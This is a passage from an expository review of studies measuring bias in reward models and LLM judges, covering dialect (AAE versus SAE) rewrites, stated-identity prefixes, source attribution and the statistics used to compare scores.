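An average treatment effect is in units of reward, which an LLM judge that only picks a winner does not produce. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore count choices. For N pairs, let mᵢ be 1 if the preference model favours the altered version in pair i and 0 otherwise, and let hᵢ be the same for the majority of human raters. Then

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

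Skew is the share of pairs in which the model favours the altered version, and miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with people. A model can have the same skew as the raters even if its miscalibration is 100%. This happens if, out of 100 pairs, the model favours the altered version in 50 and the raters favour it in the other 50. Each of Bharadwaj and colleagues' human comparisons used 100 pairs, so a measured skew of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

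Bharadwaj and colleagues compare a model's skew with the human skew, since people may have good reasons to prefer a list or a longer answer. That benchmark suits features that can make a reply more useful, but it works poorly for dialect, because a preference model that reproduced its raters' prejudice against AAE would show no miscalibration. The invariance criterion instead sets the benchmark at 50% for two texts with the same content, whatever the raters prefer.

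The human majority can also be a weak standard. Each pair received three judgements, with ties allowed. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored a unanimous verdict as full agreement and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds, and left out ties and three-way splits. Average agreement ranged from 85.7% for vague answers to 71.9% for long ones. Three people flipping coins would average 75% on this scale, though the comparison is rough because the judges could also choose a tie. For length, the "human preference" in many pairs may therefore be little more than chance, and no preference model could match it reliably.

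Neither measure records how far apart the scores are. A reply that wins by 0.01 points counts the same as one that wins by 3, so a skew of 90% may reflect a strong preference or a slight but consistent one. Skew is therefore suitable for testing the weak thesis, that wording shifts scores, but much less suitable for testing the strong one.

### Checking that the meaning survived

A rewriting test depends on the quality of its rewrites, and some go badly wrong. Reber and colleagues found that when a reply was itself a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it. Some texts also had no attribute to reverse. For example, when asked to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative sentiment, GPT-4o wrote of clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square".

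Subtler changes in content are harder to catch. He and colleagues tested whether a reward model favours replies that answer the question before giving context. The question was why cattle can fly, and the muddled reply mentioned cattle having wings. The edit put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. This put an answer first, but it also added a clear, correct claim that the reply had lacked, so nobody can tell from the scores which change the reward model responded to.

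Several checks can help prevent or detect unintended changes in a rewrite. Shin and Sala tell the rewriter to keep the original claims, sentiment and numbers, and run programs that reject any rewrite that breaks preset constraints. Reber and colleagues read samples and compare the scores of the original texts with those of texts rewritten twice. Both sets have the same attribute, so their scores should match if the rewriter has changed nothing else, but they did not. This check shows that unintended changes exist, but not whether they differ by direction.

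A third kind of check uses an embedding model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. The model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, applied this measure to two collections of dialect pairs: SAE sentences that a rule-based program had converted into five other dialects, and AAE tweets that people had rewritten in SAE. For comparison, Yang also damaged the SAE texts at random and translated them into other languages.

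| Text compared with the SAE version | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Rule-made dialect versions | above 0.98 |
| Same text with some letters swapped | 0.956 |
| Same text with some letters inserted | 0.951 |
| AAE tweet, with SAE version written by a person | 0.92 |
| Same text with 15% of letters dropped | 0.840 |
| Translations into six languages | 0.534 to 0.872 |
| Unrelated text | 0.41 |

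All rows except the first and last come from the tweets. The texts in each dialect pair are far more alike than unrelated texts, which rules out gross errors such as a rewriter answering the question. Yang also checked whether the embedding model was giving low similarity to text that language models predict poorly, and found that it tended to do the opposite.

Still, a similarity of 0.98 is only limited evidence that a rule-made version kept the meaning. These versions keep most of the original words, but so would a rewrite that lost a single "not". A person's careful translation of a tweet scored below a copy with scrambled letters, which shows that the measure responds to form as well as meaning. The score of 0.92 doesn't establish a loss of meaning either, since the people who rewrote the tweets may have changed more words to get the sense right. A high similarity is a reason not to discard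 a pair, but someone who knows both dialects has to read the two texts to establish that they make the same claims.

Smaller effects require more accurate rewrites. Shin and Sala derive a limit on the error in their method's estimate of how judges respond to surface traits. This limit grows with the systematic error and the sampling error, and shrinks as the response to the rewritten trait gets stronger. Adding more pairs reduces only the sampling error. Rewrites good enough to detect a large preference for long replies may therefore be too crude to detect a small preference for one political term.

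### Scores under different prompts

All the tests so far keep the prompt fixed and change the reply. To learn what happens when the user writes in AAE or mentions being a woman, researchers change the prompt instead. If the same reply scores differently under the two prompts, the difference is not necessarily bias.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, explain why comparing scores across prompts is unsafe. Bradley-Terry training ignores any constant added to every score under one prompt, so scores under different prompts need not share a scale. A reward model could score every reply to an AAE prompt two points lower than the same reply to an SAE prompt and still rank the replies to each prompt identically. Many training algorithms compare only replies to the same prompt, so under them the two-point gap would not change what the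 policy learns.

The remedy is to score both replies under the same prompt. To test whether a chatbot gives worse answers to women, Demir and colleagues take its answer to a man, swap the gendered words, and score both this version and the chatbot's answer to a woman as replies to the woman's prompt. They then do the same with the man's prompt. Any constant tied to the prompt affects both scores equally, so it cancels out when they are compared.

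To test the reward model itself, a researcher can score two replies under each prompt and check whether the gap between them changes. Suppose, in another invented example, that a detailed reply scores 3.0 and a simple one 2.0 under the SAE prompt. Scores of 1.0 and 0.0 under the AAE prompt would be no evidence of different treatment, because the gap is the same. Scores of 1.0 and 1.5 would mean that the model favours simpler answers for AAE speakers. Yang tests reward models by scoring the same correct answer after an SAE question and after its AAE version, so the results are open to this objection.

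### Separating a position from its vocabulary

In political texts, position and vocabulary usually go together. People who want more police, for example, tend to use different words from people who want fewer. If a reward model scores the first group's texts higher, the reason could be the position, the vocabulary or both. A two-by-two design separates the two effects by adding texts that argue each position in the other side's vocabulary, which people seldom write. The scores below are invented, and all four texts answer the same prompt.

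| | In A's vocabulary | In B's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Position A | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Position B | 1.6 | 0.8 |

In the ordinary comparison, position A in its own vocabulary scores 1.2 points higher than position B in its own. Switching from position A to B lowers the score by 0.4 in either column, and switching from A's vocabulary to B's lowers it by 0.8 in either row. So two-thirds of what looked like a preference for position A is a preference for the way its supporters write. The strong thesis holds for this imaginary model, since position B in A's vocabulary (1.6) beats position A in B's vocabulary (1.2). If every set of four texts had these scores, the model would favour position A in 100% of pairs with matching vocabulary and A's vocabulary in 100% of pairs with matching positions, so skew would not show that vocabulary has the larger effect.

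Real scores will seldom divide so neatly. Suppose position B in A's vocabulary scored 1.0 instead of 1.6. Changing the position from A to B would then lower the score by 1.0 in A's vocabulary but by only 0.4 in B's. Changing the vocabulary from A's to B's would lower it by 0.8 for position A but by only 0.2 for position B. The average effects, 0.7 for position and 0.5 for vocabulary, still add up to 1.2, but they hide an interaction, which is that the model scores text higher when A's position and A's vocabulary appear together. The model may be responding to how natural the text sounds, because the mixed combinations are rare in its training data and a rewriter may produce them clumsily.

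The position is also harder to change than the vocabulary. Replacing "more" with "fewer" reverses "The city should hire more police officers," but the claim that help usually comes late, which supports hiring more officers, is a poor reason to hire fewer. If the reasons stay the same, one of the two texts contains a bad argument and deserves a lower score. If they change too, the measured effect of position includes the quality of the new reasons. Bare statements of position avoid this problem, but they are much shorter and simpler than the replies that reward models usually score.

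## Experiments that change only the dialect

King, who tested human listeners with alibi recordings, also helped adapt the matched-guise technique to language models. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) placed each text in an unfinished sentence about what a person who says it tends to be like. They then recorded the probability the model assigned to each adjective in a list as the next word. One set of texts paired 2,019 AAE tweets with their SAE translations, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". A second set contained unrelated tweets in each dialect. They tested 12 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

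In the older models, the five adjectives most strongly linked to AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Participants in studies from 1933 and 1951 had picked the same three for African Americans. The top adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, but all negative when they asked about people who had written texts in AAE. These hidden associations were about as strong in GPT-3.5 as in its predecessor GPT-3, which was not trained with human feedback, so that training does not seem to have removed them.

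The researchers also had the models match authors to jobs and decide imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The jobs most strongly linked to SAE, such as professor and economist, mostly require a degree, unlike those most strongly linked to AAE, such as cook and guard. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used AAE and 62.1% of those who used SAE. In murder cases, they sentenced 27.7% of AAE users and 22.8% of SAE users to death rather than life imprisonment.

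These rates combine the translated pairs with the unrelated tweets, so they do not isolate the effect of dialect, although Hofmann and colleagues report that the two sets gave consistent results overall. The trials were also artificial, since a tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of a crime. Finally, the models judged writers rather than their texts, and a preference model might separate those two judgements, as King's listeners did.

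### Seventeen reward models

The researchers behind *Rejected Dialects* examined the scores themselves. They tested 17 reward models with 2 to 20 billion parameters. Twelve were ordinary reward models. The other five were chatbots trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without building a separate reward model. A DPO-trained chatbot still implies a score for any reply:

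score = log( probability of the reply after DPO / probability of the reply before DPO )

The texts came from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt has a better and a worse reply. The researchers removed the programming questions, which left 1,843 prompts, almost all in SAE. They then translated the prompts and replies into AAE with two rule-based programs.

The first program, *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022), changes grammar. It applies rules based on linguists' descriptions of AAE to the parts of speech in a sentence. One rule drops "is" and "are", giving "We better than before". Others remove the -s from verbs ("She study linguistics") or mark negation more than once ("He don't have no camera"). The second program, PhonATe, by Deas and colleagues, respells words to suggest pronunciation, so "the" may become "deh".

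The first experiment translated the prompt and both replies, then checked whether each model still gave the better reply the higher score. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by between 1 and 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%, where guessing would give 50%, so the models kept most of their ability to tell good replies from bad ones in translated text. These figures do not measure a penalty for AAE, because both replies in each comparison were in the same dialect.

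Some failures that look like a preference for wording over content may arise partly because translation changed the better reply more than the worse one. For the prompt "Divide 45 by 9", a model scored the wrong answer, "22.5", above the translated correct answer, "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5". The translation had removed the "is" between 9 and 5, which made the correct answer hard to read, while the wrong answer had no words to translate. Similarly, for a prompt asking for a partner's iPhone PIN, the better reply was a polite refusal several sentences long, full of respelled words, and the worse reply was "1234". These failures are hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the four-point drop comes from this imbalance.

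A direct test of the strong thesis would compare the better reply in AAE with the worse reply in SAE. None of the three experiments made that comparison, although the researchers had the texts to do so.

### Two sets of pairs, two different answers

The second experiment compared the scores of AAE and SAE versions of the same text. The researchers ran it on the translated RewardBench replies and on 2,365 human-written pairs. Most of these pairs were the 2,019 tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used, and the rest came from other online sources and transcribed speech. They report each model's preference as an effect size, d, the difference in average scores divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the table, a positive d means that SAE scored higher. The last row uses a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is in AAE.

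| | Machine-translated pairs | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | SAE | AAE |
| Prompt | A user's request | None |
| Range of d over 17 models | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Average d | 0.68 | −0.07 |
| Models significantly favouring SAE | 17 | 6 |
| Models significantly favouring AAE | 0 | 9 |
| Estimated probability of AAE, SAE version → AAE version | 6% → 10% (better replies) | 19% → 39% |

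Every model favoured SAE on the machine-translated pairs, usually by a medium or large margin, but more models favoured AAE than SAE on the human-written pairs. The three strongest preferences for AAE (−0.44, −0.49 and −0.65) all came from DPO-trained chatbots. Without the five chatbots, the values on the human-written pairs range from −0.26 to 0.33 and average almost exactly zero.

The last row shows that, according to the classifier, the human-written pairs differ far more in dialect than the machine-translated pairs, yet it was the machine-translated pairs that produced the consistent penalty. The classifier was trained on tweets and may misjudge other kinds of text, such as a chatbot's reply about identity theft. Even so, if these models simply penalised AAE, the texts with the most AAE should have scored lower than their counterparts, not about the same.

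The researchers also correlated each text's estimated probability of being AAE with its score. In the human-written set, nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to texts that were more like AAE, which the researchers think partly reconciles the two results. However, this correlation compares texts on different subjects, so it has the same weakness as comparing average scores and is weaker evidence than the paired comparison.

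In their third experiment, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and changed only the reply, and every model still scored SAE replies higher. This rules out one explanation for the large penalty found earlier, when they had translated the prompts as well as the replies and the scores might not have shared a scale. The effect sizes ran from 0.39 to 0.96 after SAE prompts (average 0.62) and from 0.34 to 0.85 after AAE prompts (average 0.57), so the preference for SAE replies is almost as strong when the user writes in AAE. Developers who trained a chatbot on these scores would be rewarding it for answering AAE speakers in SAE, though Finch and colleagues found that some of those speakers may want this.

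The missing prompts in the human-written set are a more serious problem. Reward models are trained on replies to requests, so a tweet with no prompt is unlike anything in their training. Their scores for such texts may be close to arbitrary, which would explain why the signs are mixed. The researchers cite this as a reason to put more weight on the translated replies, and they call for human-written pairs in the usual prompt-and-reply format. Without such pairs, there is no way to tell whether the penalty disappeared because the AAE was authentic or because the prompts were missing.

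The two sets also differ in which version is the rewrite. The machine-translated pairs turn SAE texts into AAE, while the human-written pairs turn AAE texts into SAE. The first set therefore estimates the effect of AAE on texts that lacked it, and the second estimates its effect on texts that had it. Because only one version in each pair was rewritten, a clumsy rewrite would lower the score of AAE in the first set and SAE in the second, which is the direction in which the results differ.

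### How good were the translations?

VALUE is better validated than most rewriting tools. Ziems and colleagues worked with AAE speakers in Atlanta and had three of them judge each of 2,556 sentence pairs. For every rule, a majority accepted at least 91.4% of the changes. All three accepted between 57.9% and 85.3%, depending on the rule. The lowest figure was for the rule that turns "there is" into "it's" or "dey", and some speakers disliked the spelling "dey".

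Those figures apply to single changes, while a chatbot's reply may contain dozens. If each change is acceptable 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a reply with ten changes has a 60% chance of containing no errors. The speakers also judged whether the words and their order made sense, a weaker requirement than keeping the meaning. Ziems and colleagues built their output to stress-test language models, so it contains AAE features in what they call "extremely high concentration".

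Some translation errors changed what a reply asserted. In one RewardBench reply, the chatbot turns down a sexist request by saying "I cannot fulfill that request". The translation reads "I cannot fulfill no request", which refuses every request. VALUE's rule for multiple negation should apply only to indefinite nouns, so the program probably misread "that". A reward model that scores the translation lower is responding to a change in content.

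PhonATe's respellings are a bigger problem. AAE-speaking linguistics students rated its translations of social media posts at 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness. In the RewardBench replies, "birth" becomes "buth", "lines of credit" becomes "lans of credit" and "euthanize" becomes "ufenize". Some respellings produce a different word, as when "types of financial crimes" becomes "tops of financial crimes". Few AAE speakers would spell this way in a message to a chatbot, and nobody would expect these spellings in the chatbot's replies.

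Ordinary typos lowered the score of one of Reber and colleagues' film reviews by two points, so a reward model that didn't respond to AAE itself could still have penalised these texts for their spelling. Every RewardBench comparison used VALUE and PhonATe together, so the effects of grammar and spelling can't be separated. It would have helped to also test replies translated with VALUE alone, and SAE replies with as many misspellings as PhonATe introduces.

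The machine-translated pairs are therefore good evidence that reward models penalise this kind of text, but they are weak evidence about AAE as people write it. On the human-written pairs, 15 of the 17 models showed a statistically significant preference for one dialect, so the weak thesis holds for most of them individually. But the models don't all prefer the same dialect, and many of the preferences are too small to matter much.

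### Dialect and noise

Yang compared AAE with deliberately damaged text, but in language models rather than reward models. The comparison used reasoning problems that AAE speakers had rewritten by hand. It measured gradients, which are the adjustments that training on a text would make to a model's parameters. If a model learned the same thing from both versions of a problem, their gradients would point in the same direction, giving a similarity of 1.

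| Texts compared | Average similarity of gradients |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated SAE texts | 0.57 |
| SAE text and a copy with 5% of letters swapped | 0.50 |
| SAE text and a copy with 5% extra letters | 0.47 |
| SAE text and a copy with 15% of letters dropped | 0.36 |
| SAE text and its AAE version | 0.35 |
| SAE text and a copy in alternating capitals | 0.29 |

By this measure, switching to AAE disrupts learning about as much as deleting every seventh letter, and more than switching to a different problem. The figures are averages over nine models. These models also predicted AAE text less well.

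Accuracy on the reasoning problems fell by 3.09 points for AAE, compared with between 0.04 and 1.23 points for the damaged and translated versions, which suggests that AAE is not just noise to these models. Hofmann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about stereotypes. They tested noisy text and Appalachian English, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against departures from SAE could explain the associations with AAE.

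Both results make it less likely that language models treat authentic AAE as a collection of typos. They do not establish what happened with the RewardBench replies, because those replies contained odd spellings as well as dialect, and neither study tested a reward model on noisy text.

### When the user writes in AAE

Yang tested reward models by changing the dialect of the question while keeping the answer the same. Ten models from three developers, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, scored the correct solution to a problem after its SAE version and after its AAE version. The average difference was statistically significant for eight of the ten models. It was always small, with d no larger than 0.25 in either direction, and which dialect led to higher scores depended on the type of problem.

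| Type of problem | Average score after SAE minus average score after AAE |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The direction of the effect also differed between closely related models. A reward model built on the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored answers 0.41 points higher after SAE questions. Another from the same developer, built on the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, scored them 0.19 points lower.

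These differences are weak evidence of how the models treat AAE speakers, because they come from comparing scores across prompts, and arbitrary score shifts between prompts could produce small effects that vary in sign. The test also doesn't bear on the main finding of *Rejected Dialects*, because none of the answers were in AAE.

A second test by Yang avoids the problem by using the same prompt for every reply. The prompt was "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" and the replies were single words or subwords. Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored on average 0.55 points higher than those found only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". So reward models do not simply give low scores to dialect words. But the two lists differ in meaning as well as dialect, and "Calculate" is an odd answer to the prompt. A cleaner test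 would compare expressions with the same meaning, such as "wanna" and "want to".

### Which features matter most

AAE has many features, and a model might react strongly to some but not to others. Hofmann and colleagues tested eight separately, including habitual "be", "finna" for the near future and "ain't". All eight evoked stereotypes, though to very different degrees, and texts with more of the features evoked stronger stereotypes.

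*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) looks for the features that most strongly push a model back towards SAE. The study used an LLM to translate 17,479 real AAE tweets into SAE, split each version into an opening and a continuation, and measured the probability that six LLMs assigned to each continuation. All six assigned a higher probability to the SAE continuation after an SAE opening, as expected, but also after an AAE opening.

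The researchers grouped the tweets by the features they contained and calculated the average lean towards SAE in each group. In all six models, the lean was largest for tweets with distinctive sentence structure, especially negative concord, the use of several negative words for one negation, as in "ain't nobody". Habitual "be" and unusual auxiliary verbs had weaker effects. The AAE version of the police example contains negative concord in "don't nobody do nothing".

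However, the researchers compared different tweets rather than adding one feature at a time to the same tweet, so the tweets with negative concord may also have been longer, angrier or richer in other AAE features. English teachers in many countries have long corrected negative concord, so text that condemns it may be common in training data, though the researchers did not test this. A model can also give SAE a higher probability of coming next without giving AAE a lower score. If most of its training text is in SAE, predicting SAE is often accurate.

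### LLM judges

The same study included two tasks closer to judging. In the first, each model received an opening and both continuations and chose the better one. Most models chose SAE more often even after an AAE opening; Phi-4, for example, chose it 59.9% of the time. Gemma 3 chose AAE 63.4% of the time, and a DeepSeek model stayed near 50% whatever the opening. All six had assigned higher probability to the SAE continuations, so a model's explicit choices can differ from the probabilities it assigns.

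In the second task, the models labelled each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. Mistranslation could cause some of the disagreement between the AAE and SAE versions, so the researchers had the LLM translate the SAE text back into AAE. They kept only tweets whose label was the same in both AAE versions and whose new AAE version sounded natural to native speakers. Four of the six models still gave between 13% and 21% of these tweets a different label in SAE. The other two did so for more than 40%, but they also often gave different labels to two AAE versions of the same tweet, so general inconsistency accounts for much of their disagreement.

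In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs rate the 2,019 tweet pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. When shown one tweet at a time, all three models rated the SAE tweets better on nearly every trait. The gap was among the largest for articulateness (d from 0.59 to 0.69) and smallest for determination (below 0.2).

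The researchers then showed the models both versions at once. This often removes framing effects in people, but it made the LLMs' gaps larger. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about half, and d exceeded 0.5 for every trait except determination. The gaps for the other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and a small GPT-4 model, grew on most traits. The format may be part of the reason, since rating two texts side by side encourages the judge to look for differences, and these texts differed only in dialect. The pattern may not hold for all models, because other Llama models showed smaller side-by-side effects than Llama 3.1 8B did.

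Labelling the tweets as AAE or SAE widened the side-by-side gaps further in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. This suggests that dialect labels can make an LLM harsher, whereas Sap and colleagues had found that crowdworkers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect.

Articulateness and sophistication are partly qualities of wording, so a judge may fairly consider wording when rating them. That does not justify letting wording affect ratings of intelligence or laziness. None of these ratings measures whether a judge thinks a claim is true or an answer is helpful. Almost all the human-written pairs in *Rejected Dialects* are these same tweets, and on those pairs some reward models favored one dialect and some the other. The two studies used different models, but their results probably also differ because they asked different questions. A model can rate a tweet's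 author as less intelligent without giving the tweet a lower overall score.

None of these experiments had an LLM judge choose between a correct answer in AAE and a wrong one in SAE. The closest test is in *Fairness or Fluency?*, which paired English answers with answers in other languages. Most judges preferred the English answer whether or not it was correct. The language of the answer mattered more than the language of the question, and the judges' greater familiarity with English text did not fully explain the preference. This result is close to what the strong thesis predicts, but it may not carry over to dialects. AAE and SAE share most of their grammar and vocabulary, so a judge that processes Yoruba poorly may have no trouble with AAE.

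### Other dialects

There is much less evidence on other dialects. Kondapally and colleagues describe work by Bui and colleagues, who found that language models attribute more negative qualities to writers of certain German dialects than to writers of standard German. Like Hofmann and colleagues' study, this work concerns models' opinions of writers.

In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring rewards. They wrote 287 chatbot requests in SAE and six other varieties, including AAE, British English, Australian English and Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore). For each request they prepared a standard reply and a reply with the same content but with features of the user's variety. They then used the DPO score to measure how far preference training in ten families of open models had favoured each reply.

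Their measure avoids the problem of comparing scores across prompts:

matching bonus = (score of the matching reply − score of the standard reply, when the user writes in the variety) − (the same difference, when the user writes in SAE)

A positive bonus means that training favours the variety more when the user writes in it. For AAE, the bonus was negative in nine of the ten families, so training had moved the models away from AAE replies most strongly when the user wrote in AAE. After adjusting for the replies' length and their probability before training, Kou and colleagues found a higher bonus for British and Australian spelling than for AAE and Singlish in all ten families. Without the adjustment, the order was reversed in one family.

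The pooled difference is about 2% in relative probability per word fragment, which is tiny for a single word but adds up over a long reply. Prestige could explain it, since British English has a higher status than AAE or Singlish, but so could the type of change. The British and Australian replies differed from the standard ones in spelling, such as "colour" for "color", while the AAE replies differed in grammar. The training may have favoured spelling changes over grammatical ones, whatever the status of the people who use them. Rule-based programs also produced the dialect versions of the requests, so the test may share some weaknesses of the translated RewardBench replies.

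## Experiments that change only the stated identity

A researcher can add "I am a woman" to a text without rewriting the rest, so tests of stated identity avoid the translation errors that complicate work on dialect. The statement describes the respondent in a reply and the user in a prompt. A label such as "written by a person from China" describes the author of a text that someone else has submitted for judgement.

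### In the reply

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), Kumar, He and colleagues trained reward models on public preference data, then put short sentences such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of the replies. Most of the data came from Reddit advice forums, and the reply with more upvotes counted as the better one. Unlike most reward models, these read both replies together and scored the pair in each order, and the higher-scoring order determined the winner.

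The researchers defined two measures:

win-rate deviation = (share of cases in which a reply with marker A beats the same reply with marker B) − 0.5

accuracy deviation = (accuracy when the better reply has marker A and the worse reply has marker B) − (accuracy without markers)

The win-rate deviation is the skew minus 50%, the win rate expected from an indifferent model, so it tests the weak thesis. The accuracy deviation is more relevant to the strong thesis, because the two replies also differ in content.

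The main case study used a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on a legal advice forum. Between otherwise identical replies, the model preferred one with "I am a woman" to one with no identity marker in 98.8% of cases, and to one with "I am a man" in 90.5%. Its accuracy was about 79% without markers, and the table shows how markers changed it.

| Better reply begins | Worse reply begins | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
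|---|---|---|
| No marker | "I am a woman" | −17.96 |
| "I am a man" | "I am a woman" | −9.16 |
| No marker | "I am a man" | −3.66 |
| "I am a woman" | "I am a woman" | −0.10 |
| "I am a man" | No marker | +1.62 |
| "I am a woman" | "I am a man" | +5.81 |
| "I am a woman" | No marker | +8.95 |

In the first row, accuracy fell by about 18 points, to 61%, when only the worse reply began with "I am a woman". That is a large effect for a sentence irrelevant to most legal questions. Still, the better reply won most of the time, so a difference in content usually outweighed the marker, even though the marker almost always decided between identical replies. This pattern is even clearer for "I am a man". A reply with that marker beat an otherwise identical reply without one 93% of the time, but adding it to the worse reply lowered accuracy by less than four points.

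The stated identity sometimes outweighed the content. The accuracy of a reward model trained on a human resources forum fell to 47%, worse than guessing, when the better reply began with "I am a man" and the worse one with "I am a woman".

On the Reddit data, replies with any marker of race or gender tended to score higher than replies without one, and "I am a woman" and "I am black" scored highest. Reward models trained on an Anthropic dataset, in which chatbots wrote the replies, instead gave higher scores to replies without a gender marker, and "I am white" tended to score higher than "I am black". Kumar and colleagues suggest that a human self-description looks unnatural in a chatbot's reply. Such a description is also false when a chatbot writes it, which is a good reason to give the reply a lower score.

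The change of direction suggests that the models learned what each dataset rewarded. The Reddit data may have rewarded self-introductions, whatever identity they stated. The researchers did not test a neutral opening such as "I live nearby", which would have shown how much of the effect came from self-introduction alone. The comparison between "I am a woman" and "I am a man" avoids this problem because both replies contain an introduction.

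These results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current systems. The reward models had between 350 million and 13 billion parameters, and the newest base model dates from 2023. Comparing the replies side by side may also have enlarged the effect, as it did for dialect in Kondapally and colleagues' study. Few people begin legal advice by stating their gender, and Kumar and colleagues present the prefixes as a diagnostic tool rather than typical input.

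### In the prompt

Demir and colleagues tested a more recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, with the identity marker in the prompt. They used 1,737 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a person as black or white, or as female or male. In each pair, this difference should not affect the answer. A small chatbot wrote 16 replies to each prompt. The researchers kept only the replies that could answer either prompt without changes to words such as "she", then scored each reply under both prompts.

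The reward model scored the same reply about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt described a white person instead of a black person, or a man instead of a woman. The reply scored higher with the white prompt in 69% of comparisons and with the male prompt in 74%. However, scores under different prompts are not necessarily on the same scale, so these averages alone do not show that training a chatbot with the reward model would make it treat the groups differently.

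Demir and colleagues therefore separated the replies according to the prompt that the chatbot had been answering. Let a be the average gain from switching to the white (or male) prompt for replies written for that prompt, and b the average gain for replies written for the black (or female) prompt. Then

general shift = (a + b) / 2

own-prompt bonus = (a − b) / 2

| | a | b | General shift | Own-prompt bonus |
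|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.331 | 0.153 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Gender | 0.379 | 0.088 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The general shift raises the score of every reply to white and male prompts. It therefore cancels out in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm that compares each reply's score with the average for its prompt.

GRPO does not remove the own-prompt bonus because the bonus changes the differences between replies to the same prompt. When the prompt describes a woman, the kind of reply the chatbot writes for women scores about 0.15 points higher than an equally good reply of the kind it writes for men. When the prompt describes a man, the advantage reverses. GRPO therefore rewards the chatbot for answering the two prompts differently, although they call for the same answer.

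The bonus is small for any one choice. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.15 raises a reply's chance of being preferred from 50% to 54%, and a lead of 0.09 raises it to 52%. But a consistent lead can add up over many training steps. The measurement leaves out replies that mention the person's race or gender, where tailoring would be most obvious.

The bonus is an error only if these prompts deserve identical answers. An LLM judged that they do, using a policy the researchers developed with experts. About half of the pairs came from a set of health conversations, and if race or sex matters to some of those questions, part of the bonus could reflect better advice. The figures also come from one reward model and one chatbot's replies, so other reward models may behave differently.

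### In the attribution

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four LLMs each write 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, from mask-wearing in a pandemic to the war in Ukraine. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author, while the others attributed the statement to an LLM, "a person", or a person from China, France or the United States.

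When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at about 6 percentage points across all topics. On international politics, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek Reasoner and 14 for Grok 2, but by less than 5 for the other two.

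Individual statements could lose almost all their support. The examples below are not typical, because Germani and Spitale chose them to illustrate the effect.

| Statement supports | Rater | Agreement, "a person" | Agreement, person from a named country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's independence | DeepSeek Reasoner | 85% | 0% (China) |
| Press freedom | DeepSeek Reasoner | 95% | 20% (China) |
| Ukraine's side in the war | DeepSeek Reasoner | 95% | 15% (China) |
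| Publicly funded universal healthcare | Grok 2 | 95% | 0% (United States) |

The last row shows that the problem is wider than hostility to Chinese authors. DeepSeek Reasoner even agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to Chinese authors, and there was no visible penalty for statements about the environment. It explained its Taiwan rating by writing that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models expect people to share their government's position and give lower ratings to statements that depart from it.

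Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, also reads these results as a response to how well the source fits the position. Loi summarises a preregistered experiment that tests whether the effect of a source depends on the argument. The experiment crosses two arguments with two sources, just as separating a position from its vocabulary requires crossing positions with vocabularies. The table shows GPT-6 Sol's average ratings of the strength of two arguments about US policy on AI, each attributed to an anti-war group in one condition and a Republican student group in the other.

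| | CODEPINK (anti-war) | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 |

College Republicans led by 0.28 on national security but trailed by 0.02 on civil rights, so the model did not simply prefer one group. Changing the named source of the national-security text affected its rating more than replacing the whole argument while keeping College Republicans as the source, which raised the rating by only 0.08. This is the most prominent result in the study, however. Two Claude models also showed interactions larger than 0.05 on German and Swiss topics, while GPT-4o stayed below that level on every pair of texts.

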